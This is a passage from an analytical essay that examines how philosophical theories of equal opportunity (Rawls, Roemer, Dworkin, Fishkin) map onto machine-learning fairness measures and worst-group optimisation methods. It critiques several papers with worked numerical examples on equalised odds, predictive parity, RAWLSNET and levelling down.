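Two familiar explanations of why discrimination is wrong fit software badly. One is that the decision-maker feels contempt or ill will, which was Dworkin's explanation of colour bars and Jewish quotas. Software feels neither, although the people who build it may, or may carelessly ignore what it does. The other is that the decision-maker fails to treat people as individuals. A program that gives the same answer to any two people with the same data fails in this way by design. But every selector generalises, as Dworkin had pointed out about the Bakke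 case. Binns, following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, adds that people who complain about generalising often just want more accurate generalisations, such as an aptitude test instead of a rule against smokers.

Binns concludes that computer scientists use "fairness" to stand for several ideas about equality, which require different things in different settings. Most people accept tests for jobs but not for voting, even if everyone has an equal chance to take the test. Similarly, equality of opportunity may be the right aim in hiring, while airport security might need something closer to statistical parity, so that no group bears most of the searches even if base rates differ.

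A luck egalitarian would object to COMPAS, the program that scores defendants, even if its scores did not differ by race, because some of its questions concern a defendant's family, friends and neighbourhood, which she may not have chosen. Binns adds that some choices deserve protection too, since a person might stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it. The software's data will show a defendant's address but not her reason for living there, which is a serious obstacle to building a theory of responsibility into a program.

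### Equal advantage for equal desert

In the same year, a group of computer scientists and a philosopher tried to write each measure's moral assumption as a formula in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018).

1. Divide what the software knows about a person into features she answers for, such as her job-related education, and features she does not, such as her race. Call the second set *z*. The framework leaves it to society to decide where the line falls, as Roemer's method does.
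2. Let *d* be what she deserves, given only the features she answers for.
3. Let *a* be what she actually gets from the decision.
4. Her *advantage* is the difference, *u* = *a* − *d*.

A perfect system would give everyone exactly what she deserves, so every advantage would be zero. Real systems make mistakes, some of which help people and some of which hurt them. The proposed rule is that people who deserve the same should have the same chance of each amount of advantage, whatever their *z*:

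P(*U* ≤ *u* | *D* = *d*, *Z* = *z*) = P(*U* ≤ *u* | *D* = *d*, *Z* = *z′*)

Heidari and colleagues call this rule Rawlsian because it has the same form as fair equality of opportunity, with desert in place of talent and willingness.

Equalised odds follows from the rule once someone decides what an applicant deserves. Let *Y* = 1 if she would graduate and *Ŷ* = 1 if the college admits her. Suppose that she deserves a place exactly when she would graduate (*D* = *Y*), and that what she gets is the place (*A* = *Ŷ*). Her advantage is then *Ŷ* − *Y*:

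| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Would graduate | 0 | −1 |
| Would not graduate | +1 | 0 |

Among applicants who would graduate, the only possible advantages are 0 and −1. The groups have the same chances of each only if the college admits the same share of future graduates from each group, which means equal true positive rates. Among applicants who would not graduate, the possible advantages are +1 and 0, and the rule requires equal false positive rates. Together these conditions are equalised odds, and any decisions that meet equalised odds also satisfy the rule.

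For example, the college whose test correctly classified 80 per cent of the applicants in each group wrongly rejected 12 of the 60 future graduates in group A and 6 of the 30 in group B. A future graduate in either group therefore had a one in five chance of an advantage of −1.

Heidari and colleagues derive three other measures by changing *D* and *A*. One is equal accuracy, which means that the same share of decisions is correct in each group.

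| Measure | *D*, what a person deserves | *A*, what she gets | Moral assumption | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | *Y* | *Ŷ* | People deserve a place if they would succeed | Rawlsian |
| Statistical parity | The same for all | *Ŷ* | Everyone deserves a place equally | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | 0 for all | (*Ŷ* − *Y*)² | A mistake counts the same whether it helps or hurts | Rawlsian |
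| Predictive parity | *Ŷ* | *Y* | People deserve what the software predicts | Luck egalitarian |

The table is useful because some of the assumptions look odd once written down. Heidari and colleagues, for example, criticise equal accuracy because it treats an employee whose salary is too high like one whose salary is too low.

However, their example for statistical parity doesn't work. They imagine an invasive medical examination that is worth +1 to patients who have the disease and −1 to those who don't. Skipping the examination reverses these values. Every patient deserves the +1. But if 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another are ill, a doctor who makes no mistakes examines exactly those people, which gives every patient what they deserve but violates statistical parity. These patients need the decision to be correct, so the example supports equal accuracy.

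The assumption behind equalised odds matters most because so many people use the measure. Heidari and colleagues warn that a recorded outcome may reflect past injustice, and that equalised odds is valid only after someone has checked that people with the same outcome are equally deserving. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) repeats the proof, but its statement of the result no longer lists *D* = *Y* as an assumption and instead puts the recorded outcome into the definition of Rawls's principle.

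### Alice, Anna, Bob and Ben

Heidari and colleagues use an example of four job applicants to distinguish the Rawlsian rule from the luck egalitarian one. Gender is the circumstance, and years of education represent effort.

| Applicant | Years of education | Rank among applicants of the same gender |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1st |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd |
| Ben | 7 | 1st |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd |

Under the rule they call Rawlsian, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects because both have five years of education. Their luck egalitarian rule uses Roemer's ranks, so Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, and Bob may get a worse job than Alice even though both spent the same time in education.

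The second rule is a fair account of Roemer. The first treats Alice and Bob alike because they have the same qualification, which is formal equality of opportunity rather than Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. Suppose that Alice is as gifted and as keen as Ben, but left school two years earlier because her parents would pay only for their sons. She was denied fair opportunity before she applied, and giving her the same chance as Bob does not correct that. The example also breaks Heidari and colleagues' own condition that effort, in the Rawlsian rule, must not depend on circumstances.

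### Is predictive parity luck egalitarian?

Heidari and colleagues use a comparison with drink-driving laws to defend the counterintuitive idea that people deserve whatever a program predicts about them. Those laws punish equally risky drivers alike, even though only some of them crash, because luck largely decides who does.

Their fuller example is an online course that ends in a difficult oral exam. A student who fails must wait a year to retake it. Software uses data on how each student has studied to predict whether she will pass, so that she can decide when to take the exam. Students are responsible for how they have studied, so *D* = *Ŷ*, and they benefit from passing, so *A* = *Y*. Fairness then requires that students predicted to pass be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

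That conclusion is right, but the example supports it without luck egalitarianism. Students rely on the prediction as advice, and advice that is less reliable for black students than for Asian students serves black students worse, regardless of what anyone deserves.

The proof also has a problem. Roemer compares people who hold the same rank in their own groups. Heidari and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no prediction leaves only two ranks, one for everybody with a yes and one for everybody with a no. But the college that satisfied predictive parity admitted 56 of the 100 applicants in group A and 28 of the 100 in group B, so the applicant in the middle of group A got in and the applicant in the middle of group B did not. Roemer's method compares those two people, while predictive parity compares the 56 with the 28 as if they held the same ranks. The two conditions match only if the college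 admits the same share of each group, which predictive parity does not require.

### An experiment with invented utilities

Heidari and colleagues also propose their own measure, the average utility of whichever group has the lower average. They tested it on a public dataset of 1,994 American communities, each with 101 features such as average family income and police numbers. A linear model predicted each community's rate of violent crime. They rescaled the rate to between 0 and 1 and reversed it, so that higher numbers meant safer communities. One group contained the communities where black, Hispanic and Asian residents together made up more than half the population.

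They then invented formulas for how much a community benefits, where *y* is its actual safety and *ŷ* its predicted safety:

- Majority-white communities: 1 + 0.5*ŷy* − 0.5*ŷ*
- Majority-minority communities: 1 + 3*ŷy* + 2*ŷ* − *y*

Heidari and colleagues trained one version of the model to make the lower of the two groups' average utilities as high as possible while keeping the prediction error below a limit. For comparison, they trained another version by an earlier method, which keeps the sizes of the over- and underestimates similar in the two groups. In five-fold cross-validation, the earlier method quickly reduced those differences to zero but did very badly on the utility of the worse-off group. The new method raised that utility as the limit on error loosened, but the differences between the groups grew. Heidari and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no effect sizes.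 They conclude that the wrong measure can have "devastating consequences" for disadvantaged people.

The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. Heidari and colleagues judged the new method by the quantity it was built to maximise, which gave it a large advantage. The formulas also give odd results. If a community's actual and predicted safety are both 0.8, its utility is 0.92 if it is majority-white and 3.72 if it is not. When predictions are accurate, majority-white communities score at most 1 and majority-minority communities at least 1, so the white group would be the worse-off one in the calculation. Heidari and colleagues do say that they made the formulas up for illustration, and the experiment is best read as a demonstration that the method runs.

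### Fair contests and fair life chances

Arif Khan and colleagues, whose 2022 paper treated unequal base rates as a sign of unequal life chances, reject much of this framework. They distinguish two principles. In a *fair contest*, anyone can compete and people are judged only on their relevant merit at the moment of selection. People have *fair life chances* if their lifetime prospects do not depend on things like their parents' income. Each principle can be backward-looking, based on what people have done, or forward-looking, based on what they will be able to do.

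| | Backward-facing | Forward-facing |
|---|---|---|
| Fair contest | Formal: reward the qualifications people have | Formal-plus: predict correctly who will do well |
| Fair life chances | Luck egalitarian: correct for past bad luck | Rawls: give equally talented people equal future prospects |

A fair contest does not solve two problems. Before the contest, privileged families can turn money into qualifications, as the warrior families did. After it, the winners get training and experience that help them win the next contest. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls the result "discrimination laundering". The law forbids an employer to deny someone training because of race, but allows another employer to prefer people who received that training.

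Hiding information from the selector solves neither problem and sometimes makes things worse. Several American states and cities stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Arif Khan and colleagues cite field research in which employers then used race to guess who had a record, which put young black men without one at a disadvantage.

### Fishkin's bonus points

The "formal-plus" rule comes from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who asked what a fair contest requires if the warrior test is also inaccurate. The test might reward practice at taking it, so that a poor child with a slightly lower score would make just as good a warrior. Fishkin would then give poor children "compensatory bonus points" to make the predictions more accurate.

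Suppose that low-income applicants who score 60 do as well at college as high-income applicants who score 65. Fishkin's formal-plus rule adds 5 points to every low-income score. A low-income applicant with 62 then has 67 and still loses to a high-income applicant with 72. Roemer's method would give her 15 points, and she would win with 77. Fishkin's rule corrects only the test's error, while Roemer's method also compensates her for the worse preparation that an accurate test would detect. Fishkin's rule would add no points in Williams's original story, because the rich children really are stronger.

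Fishkin (2014) doesn't think this is enough. In *What is equal opportunity?*, he imagines a girl in Florida who could have been a champion skier but never sees snow and never forms the ambition. To equalise her chances, a government would have to stop parents in Utah from taking their children skiing. Fishkin thinks her disadvantage matters less than a poor child's in the warrior society, because skiing is one of many good careers and fighting is the only one the warrior society offers. So besides making the warrior test fairer, people should ask why so much depends on it. If most jobs require a degree, for example, the degree is what Fishkin calls a bottleneck, and employers could widen it by accepting other qualifications.

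In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to software and argue that no set of algorithms should severely limit a person's access to opportunity. An audit of one college's error rates would not reveal whether every other college uses the same program.

### Where formal-plus belongs

Arif Khan and colleagues match formal equality of opportunity with calibration and predictive parity, and formal-plus with equal error rates. The second match looks wrong. A test that underrates a group is by definition badly calibrated for that group, because the group's members do better than their scores predict. Adding 5 points in the example calibrates the test, since a score of 65 then means the same for both groups, but it need not make the error rates equal. Hedden's coins all have accurate labels, so none needs a bonus point, yet the error rates in the two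 rooms differ.

Predictive parity also matches formal equality only loosely. Arif Khan and colleagues read *Y* = 1 as receiving the desirable outcome, so that predictive parity gives everyone with a high score the same chance of success. But in college admissions, *Y* = 1 means that the student graduates, not that the college admits her. A college that admits everyone above a cutoff already treats its high scorers alike, whatever share of them later graduates. Calibration is still a sensible check on the test used in a formally fair contest, because a single cutoff treats equally promising applicants alike only if a given score indicates the same promise in each group.

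Predictive parity is therefore closer to formal equality of opportunity than to luck egalitarianism. But no measure of a test's results can establish even formal equality, as Castro, O'Brien and Schwan show in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*. They imagine a graduate school that requires an exam held only on a minority's religious holiday. Everyone who sits the exam, including the few members of the minority who do, passes if qualified and fails if not. Equalised odds holds, and so would predictive parity, but most of the minority could not apply.

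Their opposite example is less successful. In it, an employer has more qualified minority applicants than usual because other firms turn them away. Castro and colleagues say that true positives will be more common in the minority and that this violates equalised odds. But equalised odds compares rates among the qualified, and those could still be equal.

### The college that hires a tutor

Arif Khan and colleagues illustrate all four views with a college that admits students by a single test score. Group A scores much lower than group B, and they stipulate that the whole gap comes from circumstances and none of it from innate talent. (Two of their applicants are again called Alice and Bob, but these are different people from the job applicants.)

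1. The formal college sets one cutoff, which is so high that it shuts out all of group A.
2. The formal-plus college decides that the test underrates group A and overrates group B, and sets a different cutoff for each.
3. The luck egalitarian college follows Roemer. Alice in group A and Bob in group B are at the same percentile of their own groups, so it admits both.
4. The Rawlsian college also admits both, but then it asks how they will get on. Alice had worse schools and less money, and would have to work much harder than Bob to do equally well. So the college gives her tutoring and a scholarship.

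The fourth college changes the decision and also does something afterward. This matters because admitting Alice and leaving her to struggle could be a poor kind of opportunity, and could produce a bad record that counts against her when she applies for a job. None of the statistical measures distinguishes these two colleges, since they admit the same people. The measures might later show a difference in graduation rates, but by then Alice would have finished or dropped out.

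Arif Khan and colleagues say that the luck egalitarian college does not correct for the future effects of Alice's circumstances. That is true of the procedure they describe, but a luck egalitarian also has a good reason to pay for a tutor, because Alice is no more responsible for her future difficulties than for her past ones.

### Which reading fits Rawls

The two frameworks contradict each other directly:

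| | Heidari and colleagues, 2018 | Arif Khan and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Rawlsian | Formal-plus |
| Predictive parity | Luck egalitarian | Formal |
| Statistical parity | Rawlsian | Not Rawlsian |

Arif Khan and colleagues say that Heidari and colleagues made "critical mistakes", above all by treating principles about whole lives as tests of single decisions. A year earlier, in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich had been more tolerant of this. They listed statistical parity and equalised odds among the measures that "codify Rawls's fair EOP", and described this as computer scientists' reinterpretation of Rawls without objecting to it, although they also said that by the time software makes a decision it is too late to provide the opportunities he had in mind. They classed the complaint that the SAT underrates poorer students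 under formal equality, and did not yet mention formal-plus.

The later view of equalised odds is right, because equalised odds, like Hardt and colleagues' weaker condition, takes as given an outcome that already depends on schooling. It would come close to Rawls's principle only in a society that already had fair opportunity, where class no longer caused differences in who graduates. Rawls also says it is a mistake to demand that every change, "considered as a single transaction viewed in isolation", be just, and one admission decision is such a transaction.

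Statistical parity has a better claim to a connection with Rawls, though only as a test of a whole society. The share of a class *c* that reaches good positions is:

P(success | *c*) = Σ P(success | *t*, *w*, *c*) × P(*t*, *w* | *c*)

The sum covers every combination of talent *t* and willingness *w*. Fair opportunity makes the first factor the same for every class. If talent and willingness are also equally common in every class, the second factor is the same too, and every class reaches good positions at the same rate. The 2021 paper relies on this assumption. But the second factor will probably differ between classes as long as children grow up in families, as Rawls conceded. Equal rates also don't show that opportunity is fair. A society could promote equal shares of every class by choosing people at random, even if its talented poor had no schools in which to develop their talent.

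The Rawlsian college in the 2022 paper only partly follows Rawls. He wanted the education system to even out class barriers, as tutoring for Alice does, but ranking applicants within their own group is Roemer's idea. Arif Khan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to apply Rawls's principles to single decisions, and they call their version a modern reinterpretation.

Both frameworks represent Dworkin less well than Rawls. Heidari and colleagues cite him as one of the philosophers who distinguished what people are responsible for from what they are not, and the 2021 paper attributes luck egalitarianism to him, a label he had rejected in 2003. Neither framework includes his views on admissions or a counterpart to his insurance scheme, which compensates people for bad luck and does not decide who gets a place. He would have asked for the college's reasons for its rule, which a table of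 predictions and outcomes does not contain.

### What the readings make of the impossibility theorem

Heidari and colleagues see the conflict between predictive parity and equalised odds as one between two beliefs about what people deserve. Using equalised odds means assuming that people are responsible for their actual outcomes, while using predictive parity means assuming that they are responsible for the outcomes predicted for them. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable, so it is often unnecessary to require both measures.

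In their 2021 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues presented the theorem as a conflict between formal and substantive equality of opportunity, and argued that it is unsurprising for different values to conflict. By 2022 they had reclassified equalised odds and needed another explanation. They then argued that when people have not had fair life chances, no contest can both reward their past qualifications and accurately estimate their future success.

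The warrior society is a counterexample to the 2022 version. Its life chances are about as unequal as they could be, yet a perfect strength test satisfies both measures. Base rates can also differ without any injustice, for instance because one of two evening classes happens to attract keener students, and the theorem applies to those classes as it does to black and white defendants. Unequal life chances often cause unequal base rates, and Binns is right that people arguing about COMPAS should ask what produced the difference, but the conflict between the measures does not depend on that cause. Both measures compare the same predictions with the same later events, so it is also wrong to call one backward-looking and the other forward-looking.

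The desert-based reading is more helpful for choosing a measure for bail. A defendant is hardly responsible for her COMPAS score if it depends partly on her family and neighbourhood. It is more plausible that she is responsible for whether she commits another crime, although the records show arrests, not crimes. If the aim is to treat people as they deserve, the case for equalised odds is therefore stronger. But a judge may still want predictive parity so that she knows how far to trust a score, even if she doesn't believe that anyone deserves their score. The framework leaves out this reason, so it cannot show that the judge gives up nothing important by choosing equalised odds.

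For other decisions, Arif Khan and colleagues suggest asking whether the purpose is to reward existing qualifications or to help people develop new ones. They place bank loans near the first purpose and college admissions nearer the second. In between is a law firm that requires paralegals to be certified, then uses a lottery to choose which of them to interview and train. These are sensible suggestions about what an institution should aim for, and they may persuade a dean that a college place is mainly a chance to develop talent. But she would still have to decide how many better-prepared applicants she may turn away for that aim, and how much of her budget should go to tutors.

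## Algorithms that put the worst-off group first

The frameworks of 2018 and 2022 used Rawls to interpret measures that computer scientists already had. Other researchers have built something like one of his principles into the algorithm itself. Some of their methods resemble fair opportunity and others resemble the difference principle, so two methods can both count as Rawlsian but have little in common.

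### A learner that may not favour the worse applicant

A lender in a new market does not know who will repay, and it finds out only about the people it lends to. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, ask what such a lender may do while it is still learning. In each round one applicant arrives from each of *k* groups, and the lender picks one of them. Let *f*ⱼ be the true expected payoff from the applicant from group *j*, and πⱼ the probability that the lender picks her. With high probability, the following must hold in every round and for every pair of applicants:

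πⱼ > πᵢ only if *f*ⱼ > *f*ᵢ

The lender may never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still learning who is likely to repay. To comply, the algorithm keeps a range for each applicant that almost certainly contains her true chance of repaying. Suppose the ranges are 70 to 90 per cent for Priya, 60 to 75 for Owen and 50 to 65 for Carl. Owen might be a better risk than Priya, and Carl might be a better risk than Owen, so each pair must have the same chance of a loan. All three therefore enter a lottery with equal chances, although the lender already knows that Priya is a better risk than Carl. Priya's chance can rise above Carl's only when more records have narrowed the ranges enough that Owen's no longer overlaps both of theirs.

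This caution slows learning. An ordinary learner starts to do well after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *k*, the number of groups, but Joseph and colleagues prove that any learner obeying the rule may need a number proportional to *k*³. In that case, doubling the number of groups multiplies the wait by eight instead of two. If repayment depends on an unknown list of conditions that must all hold, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default, the wait can grow exponentially with the number of facts in each file.

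*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes this work as compatible with Rawls's principle of equal opportunity. It is closer to formal equality of opportunity, because the rule compares applicants as they are now. The rule allows a separate formula for each group, which could give less weight to the test scores of applicants whose families hire tutors. Like Fishkin's bonus points, this adjustment corrects only errors in the test.

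In a follow-up from the same year, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) dropped the groups and applied the rule to every pair of individuals. They call the rule "weakly meritocratic" and say it is not guaranteed to correct past inequities or biased data.

### Changing admissions so that jobs come out fair

RAWLSNET is a much more direct attempt at fair opportunity. Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *RAWLSNET*, start with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities. In their main example, talent and family background affect test scores, scores and background affect college admission, and college and background affect who gets a good job. The user says which variables justify unequal prospects (*J*, here talent), which do not (*S*, here background), which good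 position is at stake (*Q*, the job), and which table someone can change (here admissions). The program then looks for new admission probabilities that make this true for every value of *J* and *S*:

P(*Q* | *J*, *S*) = P(*Q* | *J*)

That is Rawls's condition, except that the example leaves out willingness. The chance of a job is a weighted sum of the admission probabilities, so the program only has to solve a set of linear equations.

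In a constructed example limited to talented applicants, 90 per cent of the rich who go to college get a good job, as do 50 per cent of the rich who don't. Among the poor, the figures are 80 and 30 per cent. If the college admits 60 per cent of the talented rich, their chance of a good job is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74 per cent. The talented poor have the same chance if the college admits a share *x* of them such that 0.8*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.74, which gives *x* = 0.88. But if the college admits 80 per cent of the talented rich, *x* would have to be 1.04, so even admitting all the talented poor would not make up for what happens later in hiring.

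Liu and colleagues ran into the same limit. In an invented example about election campaigns, good leaders from political families won 74.1 per cent of the time, and equally good leaders from other families won 42.3 per cent of the time. Equalising their chances through campaign funding would have required seven of the eight funding probabilities to exceed one, which is impossible. The closest possible solution brought the rates to 68.2 and 62.6 per cent.

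The program succeeded with data on students in India. It used school test scores as a proxy for talent and changed who received internships. Before the change, 61.9 per cent of high-scoring men and 33.9 per cent of high-scoring women earned a good salary; afterwards, 47.8 per cent of both did. Among low scorers, the share went from 50.9 per cent of men and 30.6 per cent of women to 43.1 per cent of both.

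This fits Rawls better than most of the statistical measures because it acts before the competition for jobs and lets employers go on hiring the best qualified. Its weak point is that nobody can observe talent. A school test score already depends on schooling, so holding the score fixed brings back the problem with equalised odds. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the altered network without giving anyone advice. It can generate artificial data from an imaginary fair society, which researchers can use to check whether an algorithm introduces unfairness of its own.

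Another of their tests, on synthetic personnel records from IBM, produced a result they do not discuss. The test used education to represent talent and treated work-life balance as what an employer could change.

| Education | Men promoted, before | Women promoted, before | Both, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below college | 36.3% | 37.2% | 32.6% |
| College | 36.3% | 37.2% | 32.6% |
| Bachelor's degree | 41.8% | 39.9% | 43.0% |
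| Master's degree | 40.2% | 40.7% | 38.3% |
| Doctorate | 40.2% | 36.5% | 34.8% |

In four of the five rows, the program made men's and women's chances equal by lowering both. Rawls would not have required this, because he allows unequal opportunity when it improves the opportunities of those who have less, and women with doctorates had a better chance under the unequal arrangement. The program's equations required only that the two groups' chances be equal, and did not favor higher equal chances over lower ones.

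### Minimising the worst group's loss

Developers usually train a program to make its average error as small as possible, and a small group contributes little to that average. A speech recogniser can therefore do well overall and still fail many people with a minority accent. Methods based on the difference principle are meant to address this problem.

Hashimoto and colleagues show that the harm can grow over time. People whom the recogniser misunderstands stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of them and serves them even worse. Their simplest example has two groups of users, one best served by a setting of 1 and the other by −1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the setting the company picks. When the groups are equal in size, the setting with the lowest average loss is 0, and everyone loses 1. If the first group grows to 55 per cent of users, that setting moves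 to 0.1, the larger group's loss falls to 0.81 and the smaller group's rises to 1.21. If a share e^(−loss) of each group comes back, the company keeps 44 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one, and the setting moves further towards the larger group. In a simulation that began with two equal groups and nearly equal accuracy, one group had almost disappeared after 500 rounds.

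The remedy is to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest, max*ₖ* *R*ₖ, where *R*ₖ is the average loss in group *k*. In the example this keeps the setting at 0. But a company often doesn't know its users' accents or race, or even which groups matter. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore minimise the worst average loss over every way of reweighting the data within a certain distance *r* of the original:

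max E_Q[loss], over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ *r*

Here P is the actual mix of users, Q is a reweighted mix, and D (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far apart they are. If a group makes up a share α of users, a mix of that group alone has a divergence from P of at most *r* = (1/α − 1)². For a group of 20 per cent, *r* is 16. So if the company protects against every mix with a divergence of up to 16, it also protects every group that makes up at least 20 per cent of users, whoever its members are. But it also protects against many mixes that correspond to no real group, which makes the guarantee loose.

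In a test with crowd workers using a text autocomplete program, the method raised satisfaction among minority users and made the gap less likely to grow. Later researchers adapted the idea in several ways. A 2020 method by Lahoti and colleagues trains a second program to find the weights on the training examples that give the first program the highest error.

Hashimoto and colleagues call their work a "direct instantiation" of Rawls's theory, with accuracy as the resource to share out. They also borrow his claim that the difference principle makes a society stable, because the worst off have reason to support it. The resemblance is weak on this point, since Rawls had in mind citizens who accept their institutions as just, while a customer may keep using a speech recogniser only because it works.

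### Three models

A constructed example separates worst-group protection from the other aims. Two groups are of equal size, and a developer can choose among three models with these error rates:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 15 points | 20% |
| Y | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Z | 12% | 16% | 14% | 4 points | 16% |

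X is best by average accuracy, Y by strict parity, and Z by worst-group protection. If only X and Y were available, a rule based solely on the worst group's error would rank them equally, although Y is worse for group 1 and no better for group 2. The rule needs a tie-breaker, such as comparing the second-worst group's error next.

Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a formula with a dial that runs from the average to the worst case. If ℓᵢ is the loss of person *i* and there are *n* people, the program minimises

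*L*(λ) = (1/λ) × log[(1/*n*) Σ e^(λℓᵢ)]

When λ is close to zero, this is the average loss. As λ grows, the largest loss dominates the sum, and *L* approaches the worst person's loss. Putting the two groups' error rates, in percentage points, in place of individual losses gives:

| λ | X | Y | Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.8 | 20 | 14.0 | X |
| 0.1 | 15.1 | 20 | 14.2 | Z |
| 1 | 19.3 | 20 | 15.3 | Z |

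The choice changes from X to Z when λ is about 0.06. Y never wins.

Rigobon interprets λ as the risk aversion of someone who does not know which person in the data she will be, and suggests setting it higher for high-stakes decisions, such as those in credit and criminal justice, than for minor ones. He presents this as a relaxed version of Rawls's veil of ignorance, but Rawls did not want his principle to depend on risk aversion. The proposal is at least as close to Dworkin's insurance scheme, where the amount of protection depends on how much people would give up for it.

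Rigobon prefers to protect the worst-off *individual*, arguing that people behind the veil of ignorance would not know their group either. But Rawls judges institutions by how they affect a representative person in each social position, which favours protecting the worst-off group. The person whose outcome is predicted least accurately may also just be an unusual case or an error in the records.

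Rigobon varied λ on five public datasets, including the COMPAS records and defaults at a Taiwanese bank. With a simple model, raising λ lowered the largest individual loss but raised the average loss in the COMPAS data and in a dataset on local crime. It made little difference in the other three. In the COMPAS data, raising λ also brought the racial groups' losses closer together, but it increased both the average group's loss and the worst-off group's loss, even though it reduced the largest loss for any individual defendant. Rigobon measured these losses on the training data, so they do not show how the models would perform on new people.

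### How much accuracy to give up

Rigobon argues that such choices, which developers often describe as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, involve a conflict between two views of distribution. Minimising the average error counts everybody's error equally, which is what a utilitarian means by fairness. He also found that the trade-off can change. On the COMPAS data, neural networks could reduce the largest individual loss considerably with hardly any effect on the average.

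Under the difference principle, a developer should keep giving up accuracy until doing so no longer helps the worst-off group. Moving from X to Z adds 1.5 points to the average error but cuts the worst-off group's by 4, so the developer should do it. Moving on to Y would add another 6 points to the average error and help nobody. This rule is more definite than advice to "balance" the two aims, and it gives the developer a reason to stop at Z.

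The principle is too definite in other cases. Suppose a fourth model has an error rate of 15.9 per cent in both groups. Under the principle, it is better than Z, even though it adds 3.9 points to group 1's error rate and takes only 0.1 points off group 2's. Arneson made the same complaint about pennies for the poorest. Rigobon's formula avoids this unless λ is above about 7, but somebody has to choose λ. A developer who thinks the worst-off group should have some but not absolute priority faces Andrew Williams's problem of judgement again.

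### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means making one group worse off for the sake of equality without making anyone better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that common fairness methods do this routinely. Their example is a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. A hospital can set the program to classify borderline black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. A gap may remain even after the hospital has done this as far as is reasonable. The hospital could close the gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but then more white patients would have undiagnosed cancer and no black patient would be better off.

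Parity can lower one group's rate without anyone intending it. It requires two rates to be equal but doesn't set how high they should be, and developers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have some of these, so the way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is to raise one group's rate a little and lower the other's.

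Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Each time, the tool closed the gap partly by reducing the better-off group's rate. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for *every* group. Developers can easily miss this because they tend to report only the gap. In the table above, Y looks best if you read only the gap column.

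Raising the better-off group's error rate is not levelling down if it is necessary to reduce errors in the worse-off group. Z makes more errors than X in group 1 but fewer in group 2. If a developer could reduce group 2's error rate to 16 per cent while keeping group 1's at 5 per cent, choosing Z would also be levelling down.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether such losses are avoidable by replacing parity with a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires every group's rate to reach a certain level and cannot be met by lowering another group's rate. On American census data, they raised women's rate of favourable predictions to the level it had reached under ordinary parity and left men's rate unchanged. The predictions were more accurate than under parity, and women did equally well, so lowering men's rate had not benefited them. Raising women's rate to men's original level reduced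 accuracy further.

That is good evidence against parity when the number of favourable decisions is unlimited, as with cancer scans. But a college with 100 places can't admit more poor applicants without admitting fewer rich ones. A minimum also differs from the difference principle, because it gives no weight to a group's further gains once the group has reached it. With a ceiling of 20 per cent on errors, X, Y and Z all pass, and X is chosen because it is the most accurate. With a ceiling of 18 per cent, only Z passes, so the choice depends on who sets the ceiling.

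### What an egalitarian can say for parity

The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen goes further in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, arguing that there is no moral reason to pursue parity for its own sake. In one of his cases, a hospital's tumour test is 99 per cent accurate for the majority and 95 per cent for a minority, and nobody can improve the second figure. Reducing the test's accuracy to 95 per cent for everyone would mean four more misdiagnoses for every hundred people tested in the majority. Thomsen thinks this would not be an improvement in any respect.

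Egalitarians developed an answer to this long before anyone applied it to software. Most of them value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that Y is better than X in one way, because it is more equal, but much worse overall. The tumour case therefore shows that equality isn't the only value, but not that it has no value.

Thomsen replies that egalitarians care about how whole lives compare, which accuracy rates often don't reflect. If the poorer group has the better test, making that test worse increases the inequality between the two groups' lives, yet parity treats this change the same as one that reduces it. The reply succeeds against parity as a general rule, but an egalitarian can still want parity where the group with the worse test is also the disadvantaged one.

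There is also a practical case for levelling down. In 2004 Benton County, Oregon, faced a lawsuit to stop it from marrying same-sex couples, and it suspended marriage licences for everybody until the courts had ruled. Supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as help for their cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly hold back a model's performance for the larger group, to give the seller a reason to make it work for everyone. Hardt and colleagues intended the same incentive when they made the lender bear the cost of an inaccurate score. This is a reason to withhold X until it improves, but hardly a reason to use Y. Even a delay is hard to defend if people in group 1 will die without the test.

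The reason for levelling down also matters. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This gave black and white residents the same thing, but in Dworkin's terms it did not treat them as equals, because the city preferred no pools to shared ones. A hospital that makes its cancer test worse to satisfy a fairness formula shows no such contempt for anyone, and the objection to it is that it harms patients.

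### Error rates and primary goods

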